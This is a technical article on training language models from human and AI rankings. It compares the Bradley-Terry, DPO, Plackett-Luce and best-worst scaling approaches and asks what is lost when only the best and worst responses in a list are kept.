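# Training language models on graded human rankings: what is lost when only the best and worst responses are kept

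## From raters' judgments to training pairs

In preference training, a language model learns from judgments about which of its responses are better. This stage usually follows pre-training on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Developers sample several responses to the same prompt, have people or other AI systems judge them, and adjust the model so that responses like the better ones become more probable. Preference training is appealing partly because relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

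A rater may rank or score four or five responses at once, but the most common training algorithms take responses two at a time. A popular way to turn the list into pairs is to keep the best and worst responses and drop the rest. The value of the dropped judgments depends on what the raters recorded and what the training algorithm can use.

### What a rater can record

A list is the set of K responses to one prompt that a rater judges together. For example, a list might contain four responses, A, B, C and D, that a rater would score 9, 8, 7 and 2 out of ten. A dataset can record this opinion in quite different forms.

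| Form of judgment | What the dataset holds |
|---|---|
| Choice between two | A over D, or whichever two the rater saw |
| Single best | A |
| Top-k ranking, with k = 2 | A first, B second, no order between C and D |
| Best and worst only | A best, D worst, no order between B and C |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D |
| Separate scores | 9, 8, 7, 2 |
| Graded preference | A slightly better than B, C much better than D |

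The full ranking and the scores give the same order, but only the scores (and, more roughly, the graded preferences) show that D is far behind the other three, which are close together. Survey researchers have long used the best-and-worst form, which they call best-worst scaling.

Large datasets record human judgments in different forms. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe the Community Alignment dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 3,603 annotators in five countries to pick the response they preferred out of four, and gathered 233,319 comparisons. For the dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people independently compared two responses to each prompt on a graded scale and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The developers discarded samples where even the three closest judgments lay more than two points apart.

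Several of these forms are special cases of a single form. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) describes a ranked choice as an ordered list of the k best items in a set. When k is 1, the list contains only the best item, and if the set has just two items, this is an ordinary pairwise choice. When k equals the size of the set, the list is a full ranking. Best-and-worst judgments, scores and graded preferences do not fit this scheme, so they need either a different model or a conversion that loses information.

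### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

To learn from any of these judgments, an algorithm needs a link between something the model computes and what a rater does. The usual link is a reward, a number that a model assigns to a response, higher for responses raters are expected to prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two rewards into the chance that one response beats the other. Write r(i) for the reward of response i, and call e raised to that reward its strength, s(i). Then

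P(i beats j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j)) = σ(r(i) − r(j)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference r(i) − r(j) is the reward gap. Nothing else about the two rewards matters: adding the same constant to every response's reward changes no prediction, so rewards have no natural zero.

Suppose the model in training currently assigns A, B, C and D strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The corresponding rewards are about 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The formula gives A an 8/9 chance against D and an 8/12, or 2/3, chance against B. The model already has the order right, but if the sizes of the gaps in the rater's scores are meaningful, it has the spacing wrong. It puts the same gap of 0.69 between each response and the next, while the rater saw small gaps between A, B and C and a large one between C and D.

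A reward model is a network trained to produce such numbers. Developers often start from the SFT model and add a final layer that outputs a single value for a prompt and a response. They then fit the network by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the recorded judgments most probable. For each recorded pair, the loss is −log σ(reward gap), where the gap is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's. Under the current model, the loss for "A over D" is −log(8/9), about 0.12. Had the rater preferred D, the loss would be −log(1/9), about 2.20, and training would adjust the rewards more strongly.

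In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the finished reward model then serves as the target for a second round of training. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize

expected reward − β × (divergence from the reference model).

The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the language model can start to produce text for which the scores are meaningless, or settle on a few high-scoring answers and lose its variety.

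### How DPO removes the separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same target without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. Write p(i) for the probability that the language model gives to response i, and q(i) for the probability that the reference model gives to it. For any reward function, the language model that maximizes the penalized objective has a known form:

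p(i) = q(i) × e^(r(i)/β) / Z.

The optimal model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

r(i) = β log(p(i)/q(i)) + β log Z.

Z depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for two responses to one prompt, and it cancels in their reward gap. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap, the uncomputable part drops out. With i as the preferred response and j as the rejected one, the DPO loss for a pair is

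−log σ( β log(p(i)/q(i)) − β log(p(j)/q(j)) ).

This is the reward-model loss with β log(p/q) in place of the reward. That term is the language model's implicit reward, which measures how much more probable the language model makes a response than the reference model does. A response gets no implicit reward for having been likely already under the reference model. The two models are identical at the start of training, so every implicit reward is 0 and the predicted chance that the preferred response wins is one half for every pair. Strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would appear only after some training.

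The parameter β controls how far the model moves from the reference model to express a given preference: a small β lets it move far, and a large β keeps it close. To assign odds of 8 to 1 to A beating D, the model must multiply the reference model's odds of generating A over D by 8^(1/β). With β = 0.5 that factor is 64, and with β = 0.1 it is about a billion. Small changes to each token (word piece) can produce even the larger factor, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If A is 200 tokens long, raising each token's probability by about 11 percent is enough, with D's probability unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

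Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong order. That weight is 1/9 for "A over D" and would be 8/9 for "D over A". When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler objective without the weight, the resulting summaries degenerated into a single repeated word.

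### From pairs to whole rankings

The Plackett-Luce model is the standard extension of Bradley-Terry from pairs of responses to longer rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. At each step, the probability of picking a response is its strength divided by the total strength of the responses not yet picked.

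With strengths 8, 4, 2 and 1 the total is 15, so A comes first with probability 8/15. Once A is out, the total is 7 and B comes next with probability 4/7. C then beats D with probability 2/3, and D takes the last place with certainty. The probability of the ranking A, B, C, D is therefore

8/15 × 4/7 × 2/3 = 64/315, or about 0.203.

Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders, and a model that rated them all equally would give each order a probability of about 0.042. Here, the order that matches the model's own ranking has a probability of about one in five, and the reverse order, D, C, B, A, has a probability of 1/315. Even a rater who fits the model perfectly would therefore produce the model's order only about one time in five, so disagreement somewhere in the list is normal.

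For a top-k ranking, the product stops after k factors. The judgment "A is best" has probability 8/15, and "A first, B second" has probability 8/15 × 4/7, or about 0.305. With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Rafailov and colleagues also give a DPO loss for full rankings in an appendix. Z cancels there too, so DPO does not require pairs.

Statisticians also call this construction the exploded logit. The blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026) explains the term with a voter who ranks three candidates. The ranking "explodes" into two pseudo-observations, a choice among all three candidates and then a choice between the remaining two. A ranking of four responses gives three pseudo-observations.

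The same probabilities also follow from a model of how the rater judges. Suppose that on each occasion the rater feels a utility for every response, equal to its reward plus a random disturbance, and ranks the responses by these utilities. If the disturbances are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the rankings follow Plackett-Luce exactly. *Survey Statistics* sketches why, and the argument can be pictured as a race. Each response's finishing time is e raised to minus its utility, so the response with the highest utility finishes first. These times follow exponential distributions, with each response's strength as its rate. A has a rate of 8 out of a combined 15, so it finishes first with probability 8/15. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, which means that the time B, C and D still need doesn't depend on how long they have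 already been running. The race among them therefore starts afresh, and B wins it with probability 4/7.

Real raters' noise need not follow a Gumbel distribution. If it is normally distributed instead, the result is a probit model, whose probabilities have no such simple formula. The noise term also combines a rater's inconsistency from one day to the next, haste, and real differences between people. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people within every country differed widely in the values they wanted responses to reflect. If the annotators of a dataset differ like that, a single reward per response is an average over people, and part of the noise term is real disagreement among them.

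The Plackett-Luce model also makes the strong assumption that the odds between two items do not depend on which others are available. A is twice as likely to come first as B in the list of four (8/15 against 4/15), and twice as likely in a list of A and B alone (2/3 against 1/3). Choice theorists call this independence from irrelevant alternatives. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) shows that the choice probabilities for any smaller set follow directly from those for the full set. This is convenient because it allows one to pool observations from sets of different sizes.

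The assumption also fails in a well-known case, the blue bus/red bus problem, which Betancourt retells. Half of commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The operator then adds a second bus, identical except for its red paint. Under the assumption, each option must now get a third of commuters, so a third of the drivers would switch to a bus just because a red one was added. More plausibly, half of commuters would still drive and the two buses would share the rest.

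Responses from a language model can cause the same problem as the buses when some are near-copies of others. Suppose A has a strength of 8 and B a strength of 4, so a rater picks A two times in three. Adding a reworded copy of B, also with a strength of 4, lowers A's predicted share from 8/12 to 8/16, although the rater has been offered nothing new. Lists sampled from a single model do tend to contain similar responses. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, only 15 percent of four-response sets produced by ordinary sampling included a response reflecting traditional values, averaged over models. Responses with similar values aren't necessarily near-copies, so it is hard to tell from this figure how badly the problem distorts training on rankings, but it gives some reason to check the lists before trusting the formula.

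### Where lists shrink to pairs

One of the two main ways to turn a ranked list into pairs is to use every possible pair, so a list of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs. OpenAI did this with the human rankings used to train InstructGPT. Rafailov and colleagues did the same in a controlled experiment on movie reviews, where they sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings and made six pairs from each set of four.

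The alternative is to keep only the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked responses in each list, as a single training pair. Tang and Feng observe that many academic studies work this way. An influential example is *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a variant of DPO. It generated five responses per prompt, scored them with an automatic ranker called PairRM, and trained on the top and bottom ones. It also encouraged other researchers to adopt the same settings so that comparisons between algorithms would be fairer. A shared set-up makes algorithms easier to compare, but it also means that a whole line of comparisons has been run on data that leaves out the middle of every list.

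Larger current projects also use this practice. For the Japanese-English models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four responses per prompt and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, score most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They took the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest as rejected, then trained with DPO at β = 0.5, using the SFT model as the reference. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the top score was above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the other score, and they dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. When several responses tied for the lowest score, they could use up to two of them as rejected responses. After filtering, about 155,000 pairs remained for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger.

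In the list with scores 9, 8, 7 and 2, A and D pass both of this recipe's score tests and become a training pair if their lengths are similar enough. The recipe discards B and C, along with the information that both were nearly as good as A. A list with scores 9, 8, 8 and 8 would produce no training pair.

Such filters have a sensible motive. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a similar pipeline, with scores from 0 to 10, that also required a minimum score difference, because scores from AI judges are unstable and a small difference may not reflect any real difference in quality. Requiring a wide gap is a simple way to guard against wrong labels, but whether this justifies discarding closer pairs depends partly on how noisy the judge is.

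### When the rater is a machine

All three of these extreme-pair recipes used an AI system as the judge. So did much of the research on richer feedback. Tang and Feng, for example, who argue for training on ranked choices, had a reward model rank their responses. A reward model can rank a hundred thousand lists more cheaply than human raters can. But an experiment on such lists tests how well a training method fits a language model to that particular reward model's rankings, and the result may not hold for human raters.

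One reason is that human rankings are noisy. A fixed reward model that scores A above B will do so every time, so its ranking is perfectly repeatable, down to the last place. Researchers who want simulated judgments to behave like human ones have to add randomness. The simulator in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) takes two scores from a reward model trained on real human feedback, converts them into a Bradley-Terry probability, and draws the choice at random with that probability. If A had a strength of 8 and D a strength of 1, such a simulator would choose D over A one time in nine, whereas one that always took the higher score would never choose D.

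Randomness in the labels can change what an experiment finds. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) built simulated annotators for preference training and compared the results with those from human annotators. Training on human data led to over-optimization, in which the model's win rate rose for a while and then fell as training pushed the learned reward higher. Reproducing this in simulation required mixing different simulated annotators and adding label noise, and the effect was strongest with both. The decline might not have appeared in an experiment that used only clean simulated labels. By the same reasoning, a method that relies on fine distinctions in the middle of a list could look better with a consistent machine judge than with people, though *AlpacaFarm* did not test that.

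AI judges can also be consistently biased. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports strong annotation biases that differed from one language model to another. Even its best procedure, which combined language models with human curation, matched the original human labels on 87 percent of objective preferences but only 77 percent of subjective ones. *PADMÉ* (2026), which concerns test data for automatic judges, compared synthetic labels with the majority vote of human annotators. They matched on 73.3 percent of pairs before filtering and 84.6 percent afterwards, so the quality of machine labels depends heavily on which pairs one keeps.

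These figures should be compared with how often people agree with each other, which is not very often either. In one of the summarization comparisons by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 67 to 70 percent of the time, depending on its prompt, while the humans agreed among themselves 65 percent of the time. The Skywork developers considered language models more reliable on mathematics and programming than human annotators, who may not be experts in the problem. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) concludes that synthetic ratings are a viable substitute for human ratings of both text and audio.

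That study also found that human raters agreed more with one another on pairs of responses that the AI ratings separated. It therefore probably matters little who scored A and D, which received a 9 and a 2. People are more likely to disagree about pairs like B and C, which received an 8 and a 7, but a reward model will put them in the same order every time.

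## Choosing how to ask: scores, rankings, or best and worst

The design of the rating task determines whether raters have to compare the middle responses, B and C. Raters who rank the whole list must put one above the other. Raters who score each response can give both the same score, and raters who name only the best and worst don't have to compare B and C. Researchers can discard judgments later, but they can't recover judgments that raters never made.

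For a list of four responses, the main options compare as follows.

| Task | Decisions per list | Pairs put in order | Also records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the best | 1 | 3 of 6 | |
| Name the best and the worst | 2 | 5 of 6 | |
| Rank all four | 3 | 6 of 6 | |
| Compare every pair | 6 | 6 of 6, unless answers tie or contradict each other | Distances, if the choices are graded |
| Score each response | 4 | Up to 6, fewer with ties | Distances and overall quality |

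Mohammad (2017) explains in *Word Affect Intensities* why choosing the best and worst of four items settles five of the six pairs. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D, so only the order of B and C is unknown. In general, naming the best and worst of K responses settles 2K − 3 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the share falls as lists get longer. The two choices fully rank three responses, but they settle only seven of ten pairs for five responses and 17 of 45 for ten.

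*Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, describes naming the best and worst as less demanding than ranking a whole set. That is plausible for ten items, but with four responses it saves only the decision of how to order the middle two, and reading probably takes far longer than deciding. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports an average human labelling speed of 260 tokens a minute. At that pace, four responses of 200 tokens each take about three minutes, whichever question the annotator has to answer. *When is best-worst best?* (Hollis and Westbury, 2018) used single words, and its crowdworkers needed about three seconds to read four of them and pick two. Much of the evidence on how to ask comes from items of that size.

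### Best-worst scaling and the MaxDiff model

Jordan Louviere, a marketing researcher, developed best-worst scaling around 1990, building on work from the 1960s by Anthony Marley and Duncan Luce in mathematical psychology. Respondents see a small set of items, usually four or five, and pick the ones with the most and the least of some quality. Researchers then combine the answers from many overlapping sets to place every item on a scale.

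Marley and Louviere (2005), in *Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices*, developed three overlapping classes of models for such answers. Their MaxDiff model, whose name people also use for the method as a whole, works with the same strengths as Bradley-Terry. In the form that Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008), in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*, give,

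P(i best, j worst) = (s(i)/s(j)) / (the sum of s(k)/s(l) over all ordered pairs of different items k and l).

Strength is e raised to the reward, so the numerator equals e^(r(i) − r(j)). A rater is more likely to name two items as best and worst when the reward gap between them is wider, and the most likely answer is the pair with the maximum difference.

A set of four allows twelve answers, because any of the four can be best and any of the other three worst. With strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the twelve ratios of best to worst strength add up to 24.125. "A best, D worst" therefore has a probability of 8/24.125, or 0.33. "A best, C worst" has a probability of 0.17, and the reversal, "D best, A worst", 0.005. The Plackett-Luce model gives almost the same chance, 0.325, that a full ranking will have A first and D last. Many software packages fit a sequential version of MaxDiff, in which the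 rater picks the best from the whole set and then the worst from the rest. That version gives 0.305, so the choice between the models hardly matters for this list.

Analysts often skip the model and simply count. An item's score is

(times named best − times named worst) / appearances,

which runs from −1 to 1. An item that appears in eight sets and comes out best five times and worst once scores 0.5. This is less crude than it looks. Under MaxDiff, each answer adds the reward of the best item minus the reward of the worst to the log-likelihood, and then subtracts a term that depends only on which items were in the set. Summed over all the answers, each item's reward ends up multiplied by its number of bests minus its number of worsts. Once the sets are fixed, those differences are all that the model can use. *Models of best-worst choice and ranking among multiattribute options (profiles)*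 (2011) establishes a formal result of this kind. Hollis and Westbury tried five scoring methods on their data and found only marginal differences between them.

The usual rule is to make between 1.5N and 2N sets of four for N items. With 2N sets, each item appears eight times. For 1,000 items that means at most 2,000 sets, whereas comparing every pair would take 499,500 questions. Each item must appear with different items from set to set, so that the answers also link items that never share a set. Mohammad collected four answers to each set, giving 32 best-worst judgments per word.

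This rule assumes one large pool of items that the designer can combine freely, which preference data rarely provides. Raters can compare four answers to the same question, but it makes little sense to ask whether a good poem beats a good piece of tax advice. Four responses to one prompt therefore form a single set. If a rater picks A as best and D as worst, A scores 1, D scores −1, and B and C both score 0. To use the full method, developers could sample 20 responses to a prompt and have raters judge 30 to 40 overlapping sets, but raters would then have to read at least 120 responses per prompt, counting repeats.

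### The test against rating scales

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) was the first systematic comparison of the two methods for labelling language. American crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were, about half of them single words and half short phrases. On the rating scale, twenty people scored each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, the terms were arranged in sets of four, with twice as many sets as terms, and ten people judged each set. Each method therefore used twenty annotations per term, or just over 64,000 in total.

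Nobody knows the true sentiment of a word, so the researchers used split-half reliability to measure how repeatable the scores were. They randomly split the annotations into two halves, computed item scores from each half, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. They did this 100 times and averaged the correlations.

| Terms | Best-worst scaling | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|
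| All 3,207 terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a modal verb | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negator | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negator | 0.79 | 0.17 |

With this many annotations, both methods did very well on the full list. The gap was much larger with five or fewer annotations per term, which is what many projects collect. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 10,000 annotations in each half, whereas the rating scale needed about 32,000. The rating scale did worst on phrases such as "nothing wrong", where a negative word produces a positive meaning. For those phrases, the two methods' scores were essentially uncorrelated.

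Individual raters were inconsistent too. Kiritchenko and Mohammad showed 180 terms to the same people twice, from a few minutes to a few days apart. In 37 percent of cases the second rating differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average.

Split-half reliability measures whether a second batch of similar annotators would produce similar scores, not whether the scores are right. If every rater favours long answers, that bias appears in both halves and raises the correlation. The measure also applies to averages, and at full size each half of the best-worst data held forty judgments per term. A training list may get only one judgment from one person, and a correlation of 0.98 between averages doesn't show how reliable that judgment is.

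This experiment's reliability test also favoured best-worst scores over ratings. The researchers split the answers to each set of four, so both halves contained the same sets. A mildly positive phrase that was grouped by chance with strongly positive ones would score low in both halves, and that agreement would count as reliability. The effect should be largest among terms that differ little from each other, so the contrast between 0.79 and 0.17 may be somewhat exaggerated.

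Kiritchenko and Mohammad left open how much effort each method takes. They counted one answer about four terms as equal to one rating of one term, although raters had to read all four terms to answer. To reach a split-half reliability of 0.95, best-worst scaling needed three answers per term in each half, or twelve readings, while the rating scale needed ten ratings, or ten readings. The two methods therefore required about the same amount of reading. Reading a word takes almost no time, but reading a 200-token response takes most of a minute. If raters will read the whole list anyway, the number of readings matters less, and the question becomes what to ask them afterwards.

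### Replications and exceptions

Best-worst scaling has also outperformed ratings in research on first impressions of faces. In *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* (Burton, Burton and colleagues, 2019), online participants judged how distinctive 30 faces looked, in two sessions several days apart. The best-worst group saw the faces in new groupings the second time, which removes the problem of shared sets. On average, a person's best-worst scores correlated at 0.66 between sessions, against 0.53 for ratings from 1 to 9. In a second experiment, on trustworthiness, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.63. Averages over groups of raters improved less. With eight raters judging distinctiveness, a standard measure of reliability was 0.70 for best-worst scaling and 0.66 for ratings. The best-worst participants judged each face in several sets, while the others rated it once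 per session, so some of the gain may come from having more data per face.

Instead of rating items, people can rank them or pick the best and worst. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, asked people twice, minutes apart, about the importance of ten life values, such as benevolence and power. One group dragged all ten into order. The other named the most and least important value in eleven sets of five or six. The researchers measured agreement between the two occasions with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Tau averaged 0.47 for ranking and 0.69 for best-worst scaling. Among participants who saw the same wording both times, the averages were 0.55 and 0.82. Most of the instability in the rankings was among the values ranked in the middle.

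The experiment doesn't support keeping only the extremes of a ranking. The best-worst participants made 22 choices on each occasion and took 8.6 minutes on average, against 4.6 for ranking. Their choices placed the middle values because they saw each one repeatedly, alongside different values. A single best-worst question about one list doesn't provide those repeated comparisons. Liang and colleagues also cite an earlier study, on labels for beef, in which rankings and best-worst answers did not agree.

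Hollis and Westbury came closer to testing validity. They collected best-worst judgments for about a thousand words and checked how well the scores predicted the time people take to recognise a string of letters as a word. For the age at which people learn a word, best-worst scores correlated with recognition times at 0.66, against 0.59 for direct numerical estimates. Best-worst scaling also predicted better for arousal and concreteness at every amount of data they tried. For valence, the pleasantness of a word, best-worst scaling predicted better with one, two or four judgments per word, but the methods tied at eight and the rating scale did better at sixteen. Valence is very close to what Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured, so this exception is a problem for the general claim that best-worst scaling works better.

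The comparison is not perfectly fair to either method. The ratings came from earlier projects with other participants, and Hollis and Westbury picked the best-worst scoring formula that best predicted the recognition times, although the formulas hardly differed. It seems more important that, for some qualities, the two methods appeared to level off at different values as the data grew. If the methods differed only in noise, more data should bring them together. The researchers suspect that people judge slightly different things when they compare words than when they rate them.

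### AI annotators

Experiments with language models as annotators support the same conclusion. In *You are an expert annotator*, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge the intensity of emotions in tweets and compared its scores with human ones. Best-worst scaling gave a correlation of 0.78. The best rating-scale prompt gave 0.62 when the model saw one tweet at a time and 0.66 when it rated four together. With a bare scale from 0 to 1, rating four together raised the correlation from 0.15 to 0.64. If people behave at all similarly, raters should see the whole list before they score any of it.

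The human scores in that test came from best-worst scaling, which gave that method an advantage. Bagdon and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on news headlines that people had originally rated from 0 to 100. Best-worst scaling's lead shrank to almost nothing, 0.684 to 0.675. When the model judged all six emotions in one prompt, as the human raters had, rating scales did better, 0.729 to 0.685. The researchers attribute this to how the scores were distributed: most headlines had low ratings, but best-worst scaling requires choosing a best item in every set, which pushes the scores towards a bell curve.

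Human and machine judgments are harder to compare when a study collects them in different formats. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), for example, measures how intense the praise in a sentence is. Its human reference labels come from 718 best-worst comparisons of four sentences each, which the researchers mapped linearly onto the seven-point scale that the AI annotators used. Human and machine scores could differ partly because of the format.

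Human comparative judgments are not necessarily the better reference. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) examines pairs of texts that a language model's direct scores and scores built from human pairwise comparisons ranked in opposite orders. Four new annotators judged these pairs blind and, excluding ties, agreed with the language model in all but one case. The two sets of scores differed both in who judged (human or model) and in how (comparison or direct score), so the test can't show which difference mattered.

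Best and worst may not be equally easy to pick. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), GPT-4 agreed with one human annotator much more on the worst text in a set than on the best (0.68 against 0.47 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance). With a second annotator, the gap was small (0.62 against 0.57). The researchers think their data may explain why agreement was higher on the worst texts.

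Split-half reliability is of little use for checking language models used as annotators. As Bagdon and colleagues point out, asking one model the same question repeatedly measures only its consistency with itself.

### Scores against choices on model responses

An assistant's answer is much harder to judge than a word, face or tweet, because it can be good in one way and bad in another, such as accurate but dull. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) provide the most direct evidence on such answers in *Peering Through Preferences*. They sampled five responses per instruction from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and independently collected two kinds of judgment: scores from 1 to 7 for single responses, and choices between two responses, with "equal" as an option. They then converted the scores into choices, so that a 5 beats a 4, and compared these with the direct choices. The two matched in only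 40.6 percent of 500 comparisons by people, and in 42 percent of 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5.

Most of the mismatches were mild. In 45 percent of the human comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In another 14.2 percent, the two formats produced different winners. That is still a lot, because it is about a third of the 41.5 percent of comparisons in which both formats produced a winner.

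Some of this inconsistency would occur without any change of format, because people disagree. When Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7 percent, with half credit where only one side answered "equal". Under the same rule, agreement between formats in the human data is about 63 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one involves a majority vote, but they suggest that much of the human inconsistency is ordinary disagreement between raters. The GPT-3.5 results are harder to explain this way, because a single model gave both kinds of judgment. It chose opposite winners in 38 percent of the cases where it picked a winner in both formats.

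The annotators' explanations suggest how the format can affect their judgments. In one case, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the responses one at a time marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Comparing responses side by side draws attention to their differences, whereas a rater who sees only one response may check it more closely against the request. Mismatches were also more common between responses of similar quality, such as B and C.

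The evaluation format also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picked responses with a reference model's, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on scores. A team that evaluates with the same format it trained on may therefore overrate that format.

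More recently, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* confirmed that people find such judgments hard. Even qualified evaluators often contradicted themselves on complex, high-quality responses. Some of their preferences violated transitivity, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Separate pairwise questions can reveal these cycles, but a ranked list can't record them, so rankings make people's preferences look more consistent than they are.

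### What scores add, and how raters differ

The weaknesses of scores come largely from how people use the scale. Burton and colleagues note that one participant may give the top mark to the most attractive face in the set, while another saves it for a much more attractive face they imagine. Many people avoid the ends of a scale, while others crowd one end. In the data of Bansal and colleagues, about 80 percent of responses scored above the midpoint, and people gave a large share of responses a perfect 7, whereas GPT-3.5 did so less than 5 percent of the time. Crowding produces ties, and 41 percent of pairs were tied on the human scores, while people who compared two responses directly answered "equal" for 31 percent.

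Some differences in how raters use the scale are harmless when training on lists. A stricter rater might give the example list 7, 6, 5 and 0 instead of 9, 8, 7 and 2. The gaps are the same, and only gaps between rewards matter, so nothing is lost. But a cautious rater might express the same opinion as 7, 6.5, 6 and 3.5, and the halved gaps would look like weaker preferences. If the scale allowed only whole numbers, some gaps would disappear. Developers can rescale each rater's scores to a common spread, but this may erase real differences, since some people have higher standards or milder opinions.

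Scores show how good each response is, as well as how far apart the responses are. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give the same ranking, and the same best and worst, as scores of 9, 8, 7 and 2, even though no response in the first set is any good. Burton and colleagues recommend adding anchor questions to best-worst scaling to recover this information about overall quality. For faces, the anchor might be how trustworthy a person must look before a participant would lend them money. For an assistant's answers, one could ask which of the four are good enough to send to a user.

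Choice models can also estimate the gap between two responses from repeated rankings or best-worst answers, but they base it on how often raters prefer one response to the other. If every rater finds A slightly better than B, all of them will choose A, and the model will estimate a very large gap. Scores of 9 and 8 would show that the difference is slight. Graded preferences such as "slightly better" also record the size of the difference, without requiring raters to agree on what an 8 means, though they may still disagree about what counts as "slightly".

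When raters have to read all four responses anyway, there is little reason to ask only for the best and worst. With one more decision, between the remaining two, they can rank the whole list. They can then add scores or say how large each gap is, and mark any response that isn't good enough to use. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor the researchers who worked with words and faces tested this combination on long responses. A designer who wants to use it should first have some raters judge the same lists twice, a few days apart, with the responses in a new order the second time.

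## Checking how far down a ranking can be trusted

A rater who ranks four responses may think hard about which is best and then put the others in a rough order. Or the rater may have a clear favorite and only vague opinions about the rest. Either way, the lower places depend more on chance than the top place, and an algorithm that treats all places alike will train partly on near-random judgments.

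We can check the lower places in a ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking of four responses as three successive choices that all depend on the same strengths. Estimates of those strengths from first choices alone should therefore match estimates from full rankings, apart from sampling error, but be less precise. If adding the lower places shifts the estimates by more than sampling error, either the raters ranked those places unreliably or the model doesn't fit.

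Econometricians usually describe such a shift with a scale factor for each stage. They multiply every reward by a number μ before applying the formula, which is the same as raising every strength to the power μ:

P(i chosen) = s(i)^μ / (the sum of s(k)^μ over the responses not yet picked).

The first stage has μ = 1, and a smaller μ at a later stage means choices there are closer to random. Suppose A has come first, leaving B, C and D with strengths of 4, 2 and 1. With μ = 1, B comes next with probability 4/7, or 0.571. With μ = 0.5, the strengths become 2, 1.41 and 1, and B's probability falls to 0.453. With μ = 0, it is one third.

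### Evidence that lower places are noisier

Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, trace the first finding of this kind to the marketing researchers Chapman and Staelin (1982). Chapman and Staelin's test fits the same rankings twice, once with one set of weights for the options' features and once with separate weights for each stage of the ranking. Separate weights always fit at least as well, so a likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. They saw that using more places reduces sampling error but brings in noisier judgments, and they recommended using only the first few.

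Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, worked with rankings of eight mobile-phone options. Their estimated weights shrank towards zero as they added lower places, so they introduced the scale factors, which let the noise change from stage to stage while the weights keep their proportions. Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi (1992) found that, on their data, a model that combined all the places failed the test even with a scale factor for each place. Apparently people had used different criteria for the lower places, as well as choosing less consistently.

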